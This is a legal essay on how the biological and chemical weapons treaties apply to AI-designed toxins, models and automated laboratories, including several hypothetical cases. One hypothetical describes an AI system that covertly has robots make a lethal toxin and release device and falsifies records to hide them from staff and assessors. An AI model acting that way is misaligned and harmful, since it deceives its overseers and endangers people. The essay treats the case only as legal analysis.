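Britain's early drafts of the biological treaty banned research aimed at producing the weapons, but the final treaty has no such clause. The negotiators may have wanted to leave research alone, or they may have thought that a ban on development already covered the research that worried them. The removal of the clause is some evidence for the first explanation. Nicholas Sims, who wanted the clause restored, came closer to the second. He argued, in a passage quoted in the University of Bradford slides, that research and development are "so intrinsically related" that a ban on development can hold only if the same condition applies to research. But he was proposing a declaration for a review conference to make, so his argument supports adding a rule more than it shows that the treaty already contains one.

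The word "develop" was a deliberate choice in the chemical treaty. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) reports that diplomats in the 1970s considered a partial treaty that would ban only some activities, such as production. In talks between 1976 and 1980, the United States and the Soviet Union instead agreed that the treaty should cover development, production and stockpiling. "Develop" should therefore cover some activities that "produce" does not.

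Commentators have mostly sorted scientific work by its purpose rather than by how far it has progressed. Leitenberg (1984), in *Research and Development in (C)BW*, asked whether anyone can tell offensive research from defensive, or military from civilian. The physicist Samuel Allison had thought not. In 1949 the American occupation authorities in Germany banned fundamental research "wholly or primarily of a military nature", and Allison doubted that even a board of scientists could help a governor enforce the ban. Another physicist, Rudolf Peierls, said it had been relatively easy to follow Germany's secret wartime atomic programme from papers that German scientists published openly.

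Leitenberg suggests that Peierls and Allison disagreed because Peierls assumed a purpose, so he knew what to look for, while Allison was talking about research in general. He concludes that people can classify research more often than they think, but only by making assumptions about its aim and the country where it takes place. He admits that this may look circular, since the aim is part of what an investigator is trying to find out.

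One of Leitenberg's examples, research on the structure of the poison ricin, is close to a modern design file. In 1968 the biochemist Ernst Chain defended British universities that took grants from the government's biological defence laboratory at Porton. Chain wrote that the projects, which included the ricin research, had at most a very tenuous relation to biological warfare. Leitenberg replies that they were both good fundamental biochemistry and genuine weapons-related research, because knowing a toxin's structure is a step towards synthesising it. He argues that the same information can belong to either kind of work, and that "government intention is the determining factor".

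American officials divided their own programme into offensive and defensive work. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they told Congress that all offensive research and development had ended. In the figures that Leitenberg reproduces, the offensive budget fell from about $4 million in 1970 to nothing in 1971, while defensive work received $15.6 million. The BWC Ad Hoc Group, which later tried to negotiate an inspection system, used the same categories in a draft that would have required states to declare past "offensive and/or defensive" research and development programmes. Tuzmukhamedov likewise says that the convention does not ban defensive research and development. None of them says where research becomes development.

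At the 1991 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention, member states declared that experiments releasing harmful pathogens or toxins in the open air, without a peaceful justification, are inconsistent with Article I. They repeated this in 1996. Calling the work research is therefore not enough to escape the ban. But these experiments use real agents, so the declaration does not settle whether a design on a computer counts as developing a weapon.

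### Is a file an agent?

A structure or sequence stored as data is most naturally a description of an agent rather than an agent itself. The chemical treaty defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", and a file has no chemical action. The biological treaty does not define an agent, but Tuzmukhamedov suggests that its negotiators took account of a 1970 World Health Organization report, which said that biological agents depend for their effects on multiplying within the target organism. He also quotes a later reference work that calls an agent "infective material". A sequence on a disk is not material and cannot infect anybody. These definitions have some authority, but they were not written with data in mind, so applying them to a file is an inference.

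The test of types and quantities leads to the same conclusion. An inspector can compare fifty kilograms of bacteria with the needs of a vaccine trial, but it makes little sense to ask how much of a sequence the trial needs, because one copy of the file is as useful as a thousand.

For viruses, however, the gap between a description and the virus itself has become small. The Stanford team made 285 phage genomes from sequences that a model had written. Review conferences have also extended the biological treaty to the "components" of agents. Someone could argue that the sequence is a virus's most important component, but it only records how a physical component, the DNA, is arranged. If a sequence counted as a component, every library with journals that print such sequences would be retaining part of a biological agent. Libraries could give a peaceful justification, but it is hard to believe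 that member states meant to require one.

In 1996, Britain warned that somebody might use information from genetic research to design weapons against particular ethnic groups. The member states' conference then declared that Article I applies to "any applications resulting from genome studies", according to the University of Bradford slides. An application is a use of the data, so the declaration supports a ban on using a genome to build a weapon, but it does not make the genome file an agent.

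### Designing inside a weapons programme

A design can be part of developing an agent even though it cannot itself be used as a weapon, just as a blueprint is part of developing a tank. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in a passage that Perry Robinson quotes, requires each state to ensure that toxic chemicals are "only developed, produced, otherwise acquired, retained, transferred, or used" for permitted purposes. A company may therefore develop a poisonous cancer drug, but an army may not develop the same compound to fill shells.

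The most direct authority on AI is a chapter by Marc-Michael Blum in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025). He writes that developing and producing chemical weapons violates the Chemical Weapons Convention "whether or not it is supported by AI". This covers a programme that uses software to help make a physical weapon, but it does not settle whether a state that has only designs has already violated the convention.

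One could argue that a design on a computer does not count as developing a weapon. On a narrow reading, "develop" means making and testing small batches before full production. The word would still not be redundant, because it would cover laboratory work that "produce" might miss.

The broader view, which includes design, is more convincing. Developing a weapon ordinarily begins with deciding what to build, and on the narrow view a state could lawfully design a whole arsenal and stop just before the first synthesis. Later texts also list development separately from manufacture. They include UN Security Council resolution 1540, which in 2004 required states to outlaw such weapons in private hands, and the Harvard Sussex Program's *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment*, which explains a proposed treaty to make such acts international crimes. But neither text specifies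 that design alone is enough, and a government accused only on the evidence of its computer files would probably dispute that it is.

Some of what a weapons programme does on a computer, such as reading about nerve agents, is research rather than development. Neither treaty defines where development begins, but a reasonable inference is that it begins when somebody selects a candidate to meet a military requirement, because the work is then directed at a particular weapon. A defence laboratory that selects a predicted poison to test a gas mask has a protective purpose, so its selection would not be prohibited, provided that any amount it makes is consistent with that purpose.

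Development can also involve much more than finding a molecule. Islamic State made sulfur mustard but had little success using it because it failed to turn the chemical into an effective weapon. Blum expects that AI could help with other tasks, such as working out how to disperse an agent or finding ways around export controls. If an army uses software for these tasks in order to attack people, the work is part of developing a weapon even if the chemical is not new.

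A state can also break the treaties by passing a design to someone else. The chemical treaty, as printed in India's *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, forbids member states to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. The biological treaty also forbids them to assist other states in any way to make or acquire the weapons. A government that sends a promising structure to a foreign weapons programme is assisting it, whether or not the file is itself an agent. Under the proposed criminal treaty, according to its commentary, a person who knowingly gave such a programme substantial help by selling "material or expertise" could face extradition.

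### AI models as equipment

Both treaties ban certain equipment, so an AI model might itself be a prohibited item, though it is uncertain whether software can be "equipment". Lawyers have debated a similar question about Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons. According to Reinhold and colleagues, a review of a weapon that chooses and attacks targets without human help would most probably have to include the software that does this. They report that lawyers disagree about software that only advises commanders. Some think states must review it if it is integral to military decision-making, while others think a state must do so only if it has decided to extend its reviews that far.

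That debate concerns another treaty, but it suggests that lawyers should look at what a program does rather than rule it out because it is software. An AI model that proposes molecules or genomes meets neither treaty's definition of equipment. The biological treaty covers equipment "designed to use" agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A design model does not use agents, and it is even further from their use than the fermenters of Project Bacchus were. The chemical treaty is narrower still, covering only equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with the employment" of chemical munitions and devices. A model that finds a poison does so before there is any munition to employ. A program that controls a sprayer or times the release of a gas could meet both definitions.

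The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses the word "equipment" in its definition of a production facility, but there it refers to equipment that chemicals flow through or that fills munitions, which does not include a design model.

On the treaty's plain wording, even a model that an army trained solely to invent nerve agents is probably not prohibited equipment. But training it would probably count as developing chemical weapons, so the army would still be breaking the treaty. A general-purpose model or a drug company's model is even less likely to be prohibited equipment, because nobody designed it for hostile use. These are inferences from the treaty's text.

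### Proposals to add computer code

In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) want member states to add "digital systems, computer code" to the equipment covered by Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention. Their wording would cover code designed "to activate or enable the production or use" of agents for hostile purposes. They are mainly worried about hacking. In one example, an attacker breaks into a company that makes DNA to order and alters the sequence for a harmless protein, so that the company's machine produces the DNA for a toxin.

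NTI's paper on the INTENT framework replies that redefinition is unnecessary because AI-designed pathogens, automated laboratories and chatbots that help with weapons all still depend on biological agents, which the treaty already covers.

The reply is right that if the hacked machine leads to a toxin, the treaty applies to that toxin. But it does not explain what happens before there is any agent. If a state has a hostile purpose, the ban on development probably covers that stage. The present text does not cover the code itself. Under the proposal, a model trained to invent pathogens for an attack would become a prohibited item because it enables their production, and a state could not keep it even after the programme that built it had ended.

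The new wording would not cover a model built to find medicines, because the code must still be designed for hostile purposes. But it would be too broad in another way, because it also covers code designed to disrupt the production of a "critical biological commodity". Borkar and colleagues give the example of NotPetya, malware that halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck in 2017 and caused more than $1.3 billion in damage. A similar program designed to stop vaccine production would count as a biological weapon even if it neither contained nor produced a biological agent. Ordinary computer crime laws seem better suited to that case.

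Member states would also have to agree that the convention covers computer code. Borkar and colleagues hope for a shared understanding at a review conference, but there are limits to how broadly the existing text can be read, and adding code looks more like an amendment. As of 2021, member states had never amended the convention, according to Tuzmukhamedov. They are unlikely to agree quickly about code, since they have disagreed even about living creatures. According to NTI's paper, after Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, Denmark and the Netherlands maintained that the convention does not cover insects.

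### One structure, two owners

Suppose an army laboratory and a drug company each have a file containing the structure of the same compound, which is probably deadly and is not on any schedule. The army laboratory used software to find a poison to put in shells, and a chemist has chosen this compound from the results and booked time to make it. The drug company was looking for a painkiller. Its software predicted that the compound would be toxic, rejected it and saved it in a file that nobody has opened, along with thousands of other rejected compounds.

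| Question | Army laboratory | Drug company | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the file a toxic chemical? | No | No | Inference from the treaty's definition |
| Is the software banned equipment? | No | No | Inference from the treaty's wording |
| Is anyone developing a weapon? | Yes | No | The treaty bans development; that choosing a design is enough is an inference |

The army's purpose therefore brings its design within the ban. The company's design falls outside the ban under both readings. The intention reading is easy to apply, because nobody at the company means any harm. Under the justification reading, a peaceful purpose must justify the type and quantity of an agent. No peaceful purpose explains a compound that is useful only as a poison, but the company has no agent. It is not developing one either, because it is looking for a painkiller and its software discarded this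 compound. The chemical treaty's default rule, that a toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, also does not apply until somebody makes the chemical. The answers would be the same for a pathogen's genome under the biological treaty.

The company can also keep the file indefinitely, because the ban on retention applies to weapons and not to descriptions of them.

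An outsider might find it very hard to tell the two owners apart. Blum warns that a state could set up a shell company that claims to use AI for drug development while it works on chemical weapons. NTI's paper, which proposes a way to assess biological facilities without proving intent, lists warning signs such as vague research objectives, hidden protocols and refusal to accept audits. An investigator could start with these signs, though a company protecting its trade secrets might show some of them too.

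The owner's purpose can also change without any change to the file. Blum points out that many AI start-ups will fail, and that a hostile buyer could keep one running as a front for a weapons programme, perhaps without the staff knowing. If the new owners searched the rejected painkillers for a poison and chose one, they would probably have begun to develop a chemical weapon.

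## Whose purpose counts when an AI system makes the choice

When the new owners of a failed drug company search its rejected compounds for a poison, a person still picks the compound. An autonomous AI system can make that choice itself, and if it controls an automated laboratory, it can also make the compound. Anyone applying the general purpose criterion may therefore face an agent that no person chose, and has to decide whose purpose to examine: the user's, the laboratory director's, the government's or even the AI system's.

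The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents that lack a peaceful "justification", and the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts chemicals "intended" for permitted purposes, but neither treaty specifies whose purpose counts. The answer therefore depends partly on the general law about when a state is responsible for what happens in its laboratories.

### What a state answers for

Both treaties bind states. An AI system cannot join either one, and neither gives it rights or duties. Making AI systems legal persons would not help much. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern corporations, have always acted through human officeholders. A court can question or prosecute these people. AI systems now act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible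 for them. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient to address this problem.

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of lawyers that codifies international law, set out the rules on state responsibility in its articles. A state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The breach need not cause damage unless the obligation makes damage a condition, so a government can break the Biological Weapons Convention before anyone falls ill. A government also cannot excuse a breach by showing that its own safety rules allowed a laboratory to run unattended.

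Attribution is fairly simple when the government owns the laboratory. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies this rule to software that attacks computer networks and concludes that attribution does not depend on what carried out the individual action. Autonomy makes it harder to hold a particular officer responsible, but that is a separate question. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* observes that most of the debate has concerned weapons that select their own targets. Article 4, however, applies regardless of the technology.

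Under the Commission's commentary, an act of the state "must involve some action or omission by a human being ...". Here, officials bought the AI system, connected it to the laboratory and left it running, and the Commission treats omissions as equal to acts. That weakens the argument that the state did nothing because machines did everything. The requirement would matter more if an AI system broke into a government laboratory's machines from outside. The government might then be responsible only for poor security, or for what its staff did once they found out.

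Whether a breach requires intent depends on the rule. The International Law Commission cites the Genocide Convention, which covers certain acts only if someone commits them with "intent to destroy" a group. For other rules, it may be irrelevant whether officials noticed what they were doing. The Commission lays down no presumption either way. The part of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention that covers agents has no comparable phrase, and the law of state responsibility does not add an intent requirement.

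This favours the justification reading, which does not depend on what anyone intended. It doesn't prove that reading correct, because a defender of the intention reading can answer that a treaty about weapons assumes somebody who wants to use them. Even careful lawyers make this assumption. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, describe both treaties as applying to agents "intended to be used as weapons", a phrase that neither definition contains.

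Their main argument is still useful here. They cite both the treaties' wording on origin and method of production and a general principle that international law is neutral about technology. The International Court of Justice relied on that principle in 1996, when it advised that the law on the use of force applies to all weapons. A state therefore cannot claim that a toxin is exempt because software designed it and robots made it. This makes the method of production irrelevant, but the toxin's purpose must still be judged.

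The following four cases are hypothetical. Each takes place in a government laboratory, so attribution is not in doubt, and involves an altered version of a natural toxin, so both treaties apply.

### A hostile official

An official in a security service wants to kill exiled opponents of his government. He tells an AI system to find a lethal toxin and to have an automated laboratory produce a small amount. He never looks at the structure and could not name the substance.

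The toxin is a weapon on both readings and under both treaties, because the official has a hostile purpose and neither treaty permits assassination. Letting the software choose the toxin does not excuse him, just as letting a hired killer choose the gun would not excuse the man who hired him. The ban on development probably applies even before the laboratory makes anything, because the software selected the toxin to meet a requirement the official set.

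His superiors may know nothing about it. The state is still responsible for what officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions (International Law Commission, 2007). Once the superiors find out, they have to destroy the toxin. If they decide to keep it in case it proves useful, they commit a breach of their own.

Much of the writing on AI and biological weapons focuses on people like this official. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* that as technical barriers fall, the intent of threat actors is becoming the decisive factor. That is plausible for deliberate attacks, and the intention reading works well for them.

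### A design that nobody asked for

A chemist at an agricultural institute asks an AI system for a protein that kills crop pests but spares bees. One suggestion is a variant of a known toxin, which the software marks as probably deadly to people. She has no use for it but leaves the file in the project folder.

Neither treaty prohibits this, because a design on a computer is not an agent and nobody is developing a weapon from it. It makes no legal difference that she noticed the warning, although deleting the file might be wise.

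Suppose she has a few milligrams of the protein made to test the prediction. Research is a permitted purpose and the amount fits it, so the protein is still lawful on both readings. Then the experiment ends and the vial is forgotten in the freezer. Like the smallpox vials that American scientists found in 2014, it is now a weapon only on the justification reading, unless the institute finds another peaceful purpose for it, perhaps as a reference sample for laboratories that detect toxins. Even if it is a weapon on that reading, a complaint to the Security Council is unlikely.

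The chemical treaty gives the same result more directly, because the chemist no longer intends the toxin for anything.

### A search for a painkiller

A government medical institute gives an autonomous AI system the goal of finding a non-addictive painkiller. The system searches among compounds related to animal venoms, uses robots to make and test the promising ones, and runs for a month without supervision. In the second week it makes 20 milligrams of a toxin that turns out to be extremely poisonous. Nobody reads the results until the end of the month.

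On the intention reading, the toxin is not a weapon at any point, because everyone involved wants a painkiller.

On the justification reading, the toxin is lawful during the two weeks when nobody knows what it is, if the purpose of the whole activity counts rather than the purpose of each molecule, as with the fire in the carpet warehouse. The search is peaceful, and 20 milligrams is a reasonable amount for testing a candidate, so the search justifies the toxin until someone identifies it. The same holds under the chemical treaty, despite its literal wording.

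The amount could change this. Suppose the AI system makes half a kilogram because its goal rewarded candidates it could produce in bulk. No painkiller search needs half a kilogram of an untested toxin, so on the justification reading the stock is a weapon, even though no person wanted it or knows it exists. This result is harsh, but otherwise a government laboratory could hold enough toxin for a large attack without holding a weapon, as long as nobody there had formed a plan to use it.

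### A harmful aim of the system's own

An AI system manages experiments at a government vaccine institute. Because of a flaw in its training, it pursues an aim that involves harming people. It has the laboratory's robots produce a lethal toxin and build a device to release it, and it enters false records to hide both. No person at the institute knows about this or would want it.

It is debatable whether an AI system can have an aim in the legal sense. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School write that AI systems, or at least current ones, do not have intentions the way humans do. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which autonomous systems persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies.

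On the intention reading, the toxin's status depends on how this debate is resolved. If only human purposes count, the toxin is not a weapon, even though the system made it to hurt people and no vaccine project needs it. A supporter of the reading could avoid this result by counting the AI system's aim as a hostile purpose. The ban would then cover the toxin, but by the same reasoning an AI system's peaceful aim might make a toxin lawful. A government could use that aim to defend a stock that none of its scientists wanted.

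The justification reading mostly avoids the problem. The institute's peaceful work does not account for the toxin, so the toxin is a weapon whether or not the AI system's inner workings count as a purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the same result because nobody intends the toxin for a permitted purpose. The release device is probably banned too, since the Biological Weapons Convention covers equipment "designed to use" agents for hostile purposes and does not require a human designer.

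Under the justification reading, one version of this case is indistinguishable from the painkiller search. An AI system with a harmful aim might pick the most poisonous candidate in a legitimate search and make only the usual few milligrams. The type and quantity would then fit the institute's work, and only the system's hidden aim would differ. The toxin would not count as a weapon before anyone discovered that aim.

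### What changes when people find out

Neither treaty's ban on retention explicitly requires a state to know what it has, so on a strict reading the government retains the toxin as soon as a robot seals the vial. Because people cannot destroy something they don't know exists, it is more reasonable to require some knowledge, provided that a government cannot avoid responsibility by telling its staff not to look.

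The Corfu Channel case provides a workable standard. After mines damaged British warships off Albania in 1946, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it "knew, or must have known" of the mines and did not warn other states. The case is only an analogy because it concerned a duty to warn rather than a ban on possession, but its standard suits unattended laboratories well. If the AI system at the medical institute had sent the director a toxicity alert in the second week, the institute would be treated under this standard as having known about the toxin from then on, even if the director never opened the message.

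Once the staff know, they need time to act. Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention gave states up to nine months after the treaty entered into force to destroy their existing stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. The deadline does not apply to a toxin that a laboratory makes today, but the option to divert stocks shows that an unjustified stock can become lawful if it acquires a real peaceful use. The vaccine institute could give a small sample to colleagues working on an antidote and destroy the rest. If it keeps everything, it remains in breach.

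The table gives the results for all four cases, assuming that the purpose of the activity counts, as in the painkiller search, and that the staff have had a reasonable time to act since finding out.

| Case and moment | Intention reading, both treaties | Justification reading, Biological Weapons Convention | Justification reading, Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile official, before and after his superiors know | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
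| Unrequested design, before and after the chemist notices it | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Not a weapon |
| Unrequested design, once the chemist has made the toxin and keeps it without a use | Not a weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Painkiller search, 20 milligrams, before discovery | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Not a weapon, though the literal wording suggests otherwise |
| Painkiller search, half a kilogram, before discovery | Not a weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
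| Painkiller search, any amount that staff keep without a use after discovery | Not a weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| System's own aim, before discovery | Not a weapon, unless the system's aim counts | Weapon, unless type and quantity fit the institute's work | Weapon, with the same exception |
| System's own aim, toxin that staff keep without a use after discovery | Not a weapon, unless the system's aim still counts | Weapon | Weapon |
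| System's own aim, small sample for antidote research after discovery | Not a weapon | Not a weapon | Not a weapon |

Even where the table records a weapon, the state may not have committed a breach. In the rows before discovery, the half-kilogram of toxin meets the definition of a weapon, but if retention requires knowledge, the government has not yet unlawfully retained it. It may still have unlawfully produced it, because its own laboratory made the toxin. A government might plead force majeure, the legal excuse for events beyond a state's control. The excuse is not available to a state that caused the situation or accepted the risk of it, and a government that leaves an AI system alone with a toxin laboratory for a month has arguably done both.

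### When a company owns the laboratory

If the medical institute were a private company, its conduct would not normally be attributable to the state. Under Article 8 of the Commission's articles, a state answers for private parties only if it directs or controls them, and the standard is high. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment, where even financing and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning its whole operation were not enough. A government therefore does not become responsible for everything a company's robots make just by paying for the company's painkiller research.

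The government still has its own duty under the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires each member state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent, on its territory, what Article I bans. Alexanian and colleagues argue that these measures include controls on synthetic DNA and that states should require suppliers to screen sequences and customers. A state is more likely to breach its duty if it has no rules for automated laboratories, or if it learns about a dangerous stock and does nothing. An accident at a company does not automatically put the state in breach.

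The scope of this duty also depends on which reading applies. On the intention reading, a toxin that a company's software makes by mistake is not a weapon, so the treaty does not oblige the government to prevent it. On the justification reading, the government must also guard against unjustified stocks that nobody meant to create. This is a much larger task and would probably require rules about what an AI system may make without a person's approval.

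### Would accidents become treaty breaches?

The main objection to the justification reading is that it would turn accidents and ordinary risky research into breaches of international law. A hospital laboratory that cultures a patient's infection grows a pathogen, and a chemist who tries a new reaction may produce a poison. If these counted as weapons until somebody justified them, almost every country with a research university would risk a violation. Scientists might avoid useful work, and governments would have new grounds to accuse their rivals.

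In 2022 Russia told the UN Security Council that it had found evidence of American-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other countries rejected the claim and accused Russia of spreading disinformation, according to NTI. A requirement of hostile intent gives little protection against invented accusations, because a government that makes up an accusation can also make up the hostile intent.

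The justification reading does not condemn the accidents that critics worry about. The hospital grows the bacteria to treat a patient, and the chemist is looking for a medicine or testing a theory. These purposes justify small amounts of unexpected and dangerous material. If retention is unlawful only once the staff know what they have, they also have time to deal with a surprise. The reading does condemn a stock that is too large for the work, or one that people keep after they know what it is and have no use for it. Treating these as breaches is not absurd, because a thief or a later government could use the stock whatever its makers intended. The preamble of the Biological Weapons Convention, as reproduced by the ICRC, states that no effort should be spared to minimise the risk of such use.

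Deliberately risky research is a harder case. A scientist may make a virus more contagious to study how pandemics start. On the intention reading, her good faith is enough to permit the work. On the justification reading, someone must judge whether the study justifies that type of agent, and for some experiments it might not. Supporters of the justification reading can accept this, since Article I covers types of agent as well as quantities. But the treaty gives nobody the authority to decide, and Raxter's worry that a state can always offer some minor justification applies here too. In practice, the justification reading would probably prohibit too few risky experiments rather than too many.

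The reply also depends on judging the activity instead of the molecule, and the Biological Weapons Convention never mentions activities. A government could describe its activity so vaguely, for example as "medical research", that the description covered any toxin. Laboratory records make this harder. If they show that the institute asked its AI system for a painkiller, officials cannot easily claim later that they needed half a kilogram of toxin for something else.

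On balance, the justification reading handles AI systems better. It gives the expected answer for the hostile official, allows for ordinary accidents, and covers a stock that a machine made for no human purpose. Its main drawback is that someone has to judge whether a justification is good enough. Two proposals are meant to allow such judgments without proof of anyone's intent.

### The INTENT framework

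NTI's INTENT framework, which three European scientists wrote for a competition in 2025, is a way to grade biological facilities. The name stands for indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Technical risk includes making dangerous agents without a justification or handling them without proper containment. Executive oversight covers leadership, training and safety committees. To judge negligence, assessors would check the facility's documents, safety plans and how it vets staff, and whether it has considered that others could misuse its research. Transparency covers whether the facility accepts audits and shares its protocols.

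Assessors would give each indicator a score from one to four, and the average would place the facility in a tier. A Tier 1 facility follows international standards closely. A Tier 2 facility's work is probably peaceful, but its safety practices are inconsistent. At a Tier 3 facility, assessors have found clear violations, concealed work or unexplained activities. At a Tier 4 facility, they have found strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could be grounds for a formal investigation.

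The framework treats intent as practically impossible to prove, so it relies on the assumption that missing safeguards can imply it. A facility with no emergency plan and no justification for the amounts it stores would score badly, whether its managers were hostile or careless. The grades are meant to cause less diplomatic trouble than verdicts, because placing a laboratory in Tier 3 does not directly accuse its government of making weapons.

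This would be an improvement for the painkiller search. Before the AI system made anything dangerous, assessors could ask who approves what it makes, how often people read the results and whether it can produce large amounts unattended. They would not need to decide whether the system had intentions.

Averaging the scores, though, can hide a serious technical risk. Suppose the vaccine institute scores one on three of the indicators because it has excellent management, careful paperwork and complete openness to auditors, but four on technical risk because its AI system has secretly made a lethal toxin with no peaceful use. The average is 1.75, which is closest to Tier 2, where the work is probably peaceful. Letting the worst score set the tier would correct this, but not if the AI system's false records hid the toxin from the assessors, because the transparency indicator measures the institution's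 openness and not its software's.

The paper acknowledges other difficulties with the framework. Combining safety with security can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations. Many poorer countries lack the resources to meet the standards, so their laboratories could look suspicious when they are only underfunded. The Biological Weapons Convention has none of the trained auditors or evaluation procedures that the framework needs, and governments have long resisted inspections for fear of espionage.

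A more basic limitation is that the framework's tiers would only show which laboratories deserve a closer look. Member states would still have to decide whether a particular stock was legally a weapon, and they would still disagree about the test. The framework also covers only biology. For chemistry, the OPCW's advisers have recommended a list of warning signs for the misuse of AI, intentional or not. One sign they suggest is the synthesis of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context", which is close to the justification reading.

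### "Risky agents without intentions"

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that liability in American domestic law often depends on what someone intended or knew, so a company might escape it by leaving a task to software that has no intentions. (By "agents" they mean AI systems that act for people.) They want the law to hold AI systems to objective standards, with people and companies bearing the responsibility.

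Courts could judge what an AI system does by either of two methods they already use for humans and corporations. A court can presume that the system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can ignore intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the system took reasonable care. Users should not owe less care because they gave a job to an AI system instead of a person.

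Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires proof of a mental state. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in threat cases to show that the speaker understood the effect of the words, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak freely. An AI system has no such freedom to protect. This undermines the argument that the intention reading is needed to shield honest researchers, at least when nobody made the choice that produced the toxin. The scientists who run the system do have such a freedom, but a standard of reasonable care allows them to make honest mistakes.

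The first method, applied to the conventions, would close the gap that the vaccine institute reveals. Making a lethal toxin and a device to release it will foreseeably hurt people, so a tribunal could presume a hostile intention and treat both as weapons even on the intention reading. But the same presumption might also cover the painkiller search, since a system that explores venoms will foreseeably make some poisons, and this would bring back the accident problem in a different form.

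The test of reasonable care works better for that case. A government that let an AI system make unlimited amounts of untested toxins, with no screening and no one reading the results, would have trouble showing that it took care. It might argue that nobody could have predicted this particular toxin. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects that kind of defence when AI developers argue that the path to an injury was novel or obscure. The rule against a lower standard for AI systems also matters because the ordinary law on people who act for others could have the opposite effect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that under that law, the more autonomous an AI system is, the less likely the person behind it is to be liable. Companies would then have a reason to supervise their systems less.

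Reasonable care is still a different test from the one in the treaties. A laboratory may take every sensible precaution, make a deadly toxin anyway and then keep a large stock of it for no reason. Its earlier care does not justify the stock. A careless laboratory that makes nothing dangerous has not made a weapon. The proposal could help member states interpret their duty to prevent violations, which is about precautions, but it cannot replace the definition of a weapon.

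Ayres and Balkin develop their proposal in detail only for defamation and copyright, where an injured person can sue and judges can gradually work out what reasonable care requires. Even there the law is unsettled. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that a British legal taskforce, in a July 2026 statement, found English private law generally able to deal with accidental harm from AI but left open how to treat systems that carry out many steps autonomously. The Biological Weapons Convention has no court that could develop a standard of reasonable care, and a stored toxin has not yet injured anyone who could sue.

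Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, would judge an AI system by what it can do. They define the weaponisation of AI to include a system's "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, so a model that can design new pathogens would qualify regardless of its developer's stated intent. Governments could then act before any laboratory made an agent. But a model that can design a harmful virus may also help to design a vaccine, and a test based only on capability would not take that peaceful purpose into account.

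## How national criminal law applies the purpose test

A chemist who makes nerve gas in her garage breaks neither convention, because the conventions bind only states. Whether she commits a crime depends on her country's law. A criminal court must also decide what a particular person had to know or intend, which the treaties mostly leave open. This requirement, called the mental element of an offence, largely determines whether a court could convict anyone over a poison that an AI system made without being asked to.

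### The duty to legislate

Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires each state to "prohibit and prevent" whatever Article I bans, but does not mention criminal law. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VI requires each state to confine toxic chemicals to permitted purposes, and Article VII requires it to forbid people and companies to do anything the treaty forbids to states, pass "penal legislation" to that effect, and apply that legislation to its nationals abroad. *Complementarity of International Instruments in the Field of Biosecurity* (Vennis, Boskovic and colleagues, 2022) explains that Security Council resolution 1540 imposes a similar duty on all states, whether or not they have joined the conventions.

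*The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sims, 2003) argues that national law has to be as broad as the treaty, because police in a country that outlaws only the scheduled chemicals could not charge someone who stockpiles an unlisted poison. At the time, only 42 member states, or 28 per cent, had laws covering all the key areas.

### The American offences

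American law has two main biological offences. Under section 175(a), in the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013), anyone who "knowingly" develops, produces or possesses a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The statute defines that last phrase more broadly than the intention reading its wording suggests. Until 2001 the definition only excluded peaceful purposes. It now includes having an agent for anything "other than" protection, genuine research or another peaceful purpose, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused planned an attack.

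Congress added section 175(b) in 2001. *Biological and Chemical Weapons*, a Congressional Research Service report, calls it a broader prohibition. Anyone who knowingly possesses an agent "of a type or in a quantity" that a peaceful purpose does not "reasonably" justify under the circumstances faces up to ten years in prison. The offense applies the justification reading. The word "reasonably" also addresses Raxter's worry about minor justifications, and a jury can decide what is reasonable.

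The lack of a justification is part of the offence, so the prosecution has to prove it. It is less clear whether the accused must know that the stock is unjustified or only that it exists. The offence covers possession but not development, so it does not apply to a design on a computer.

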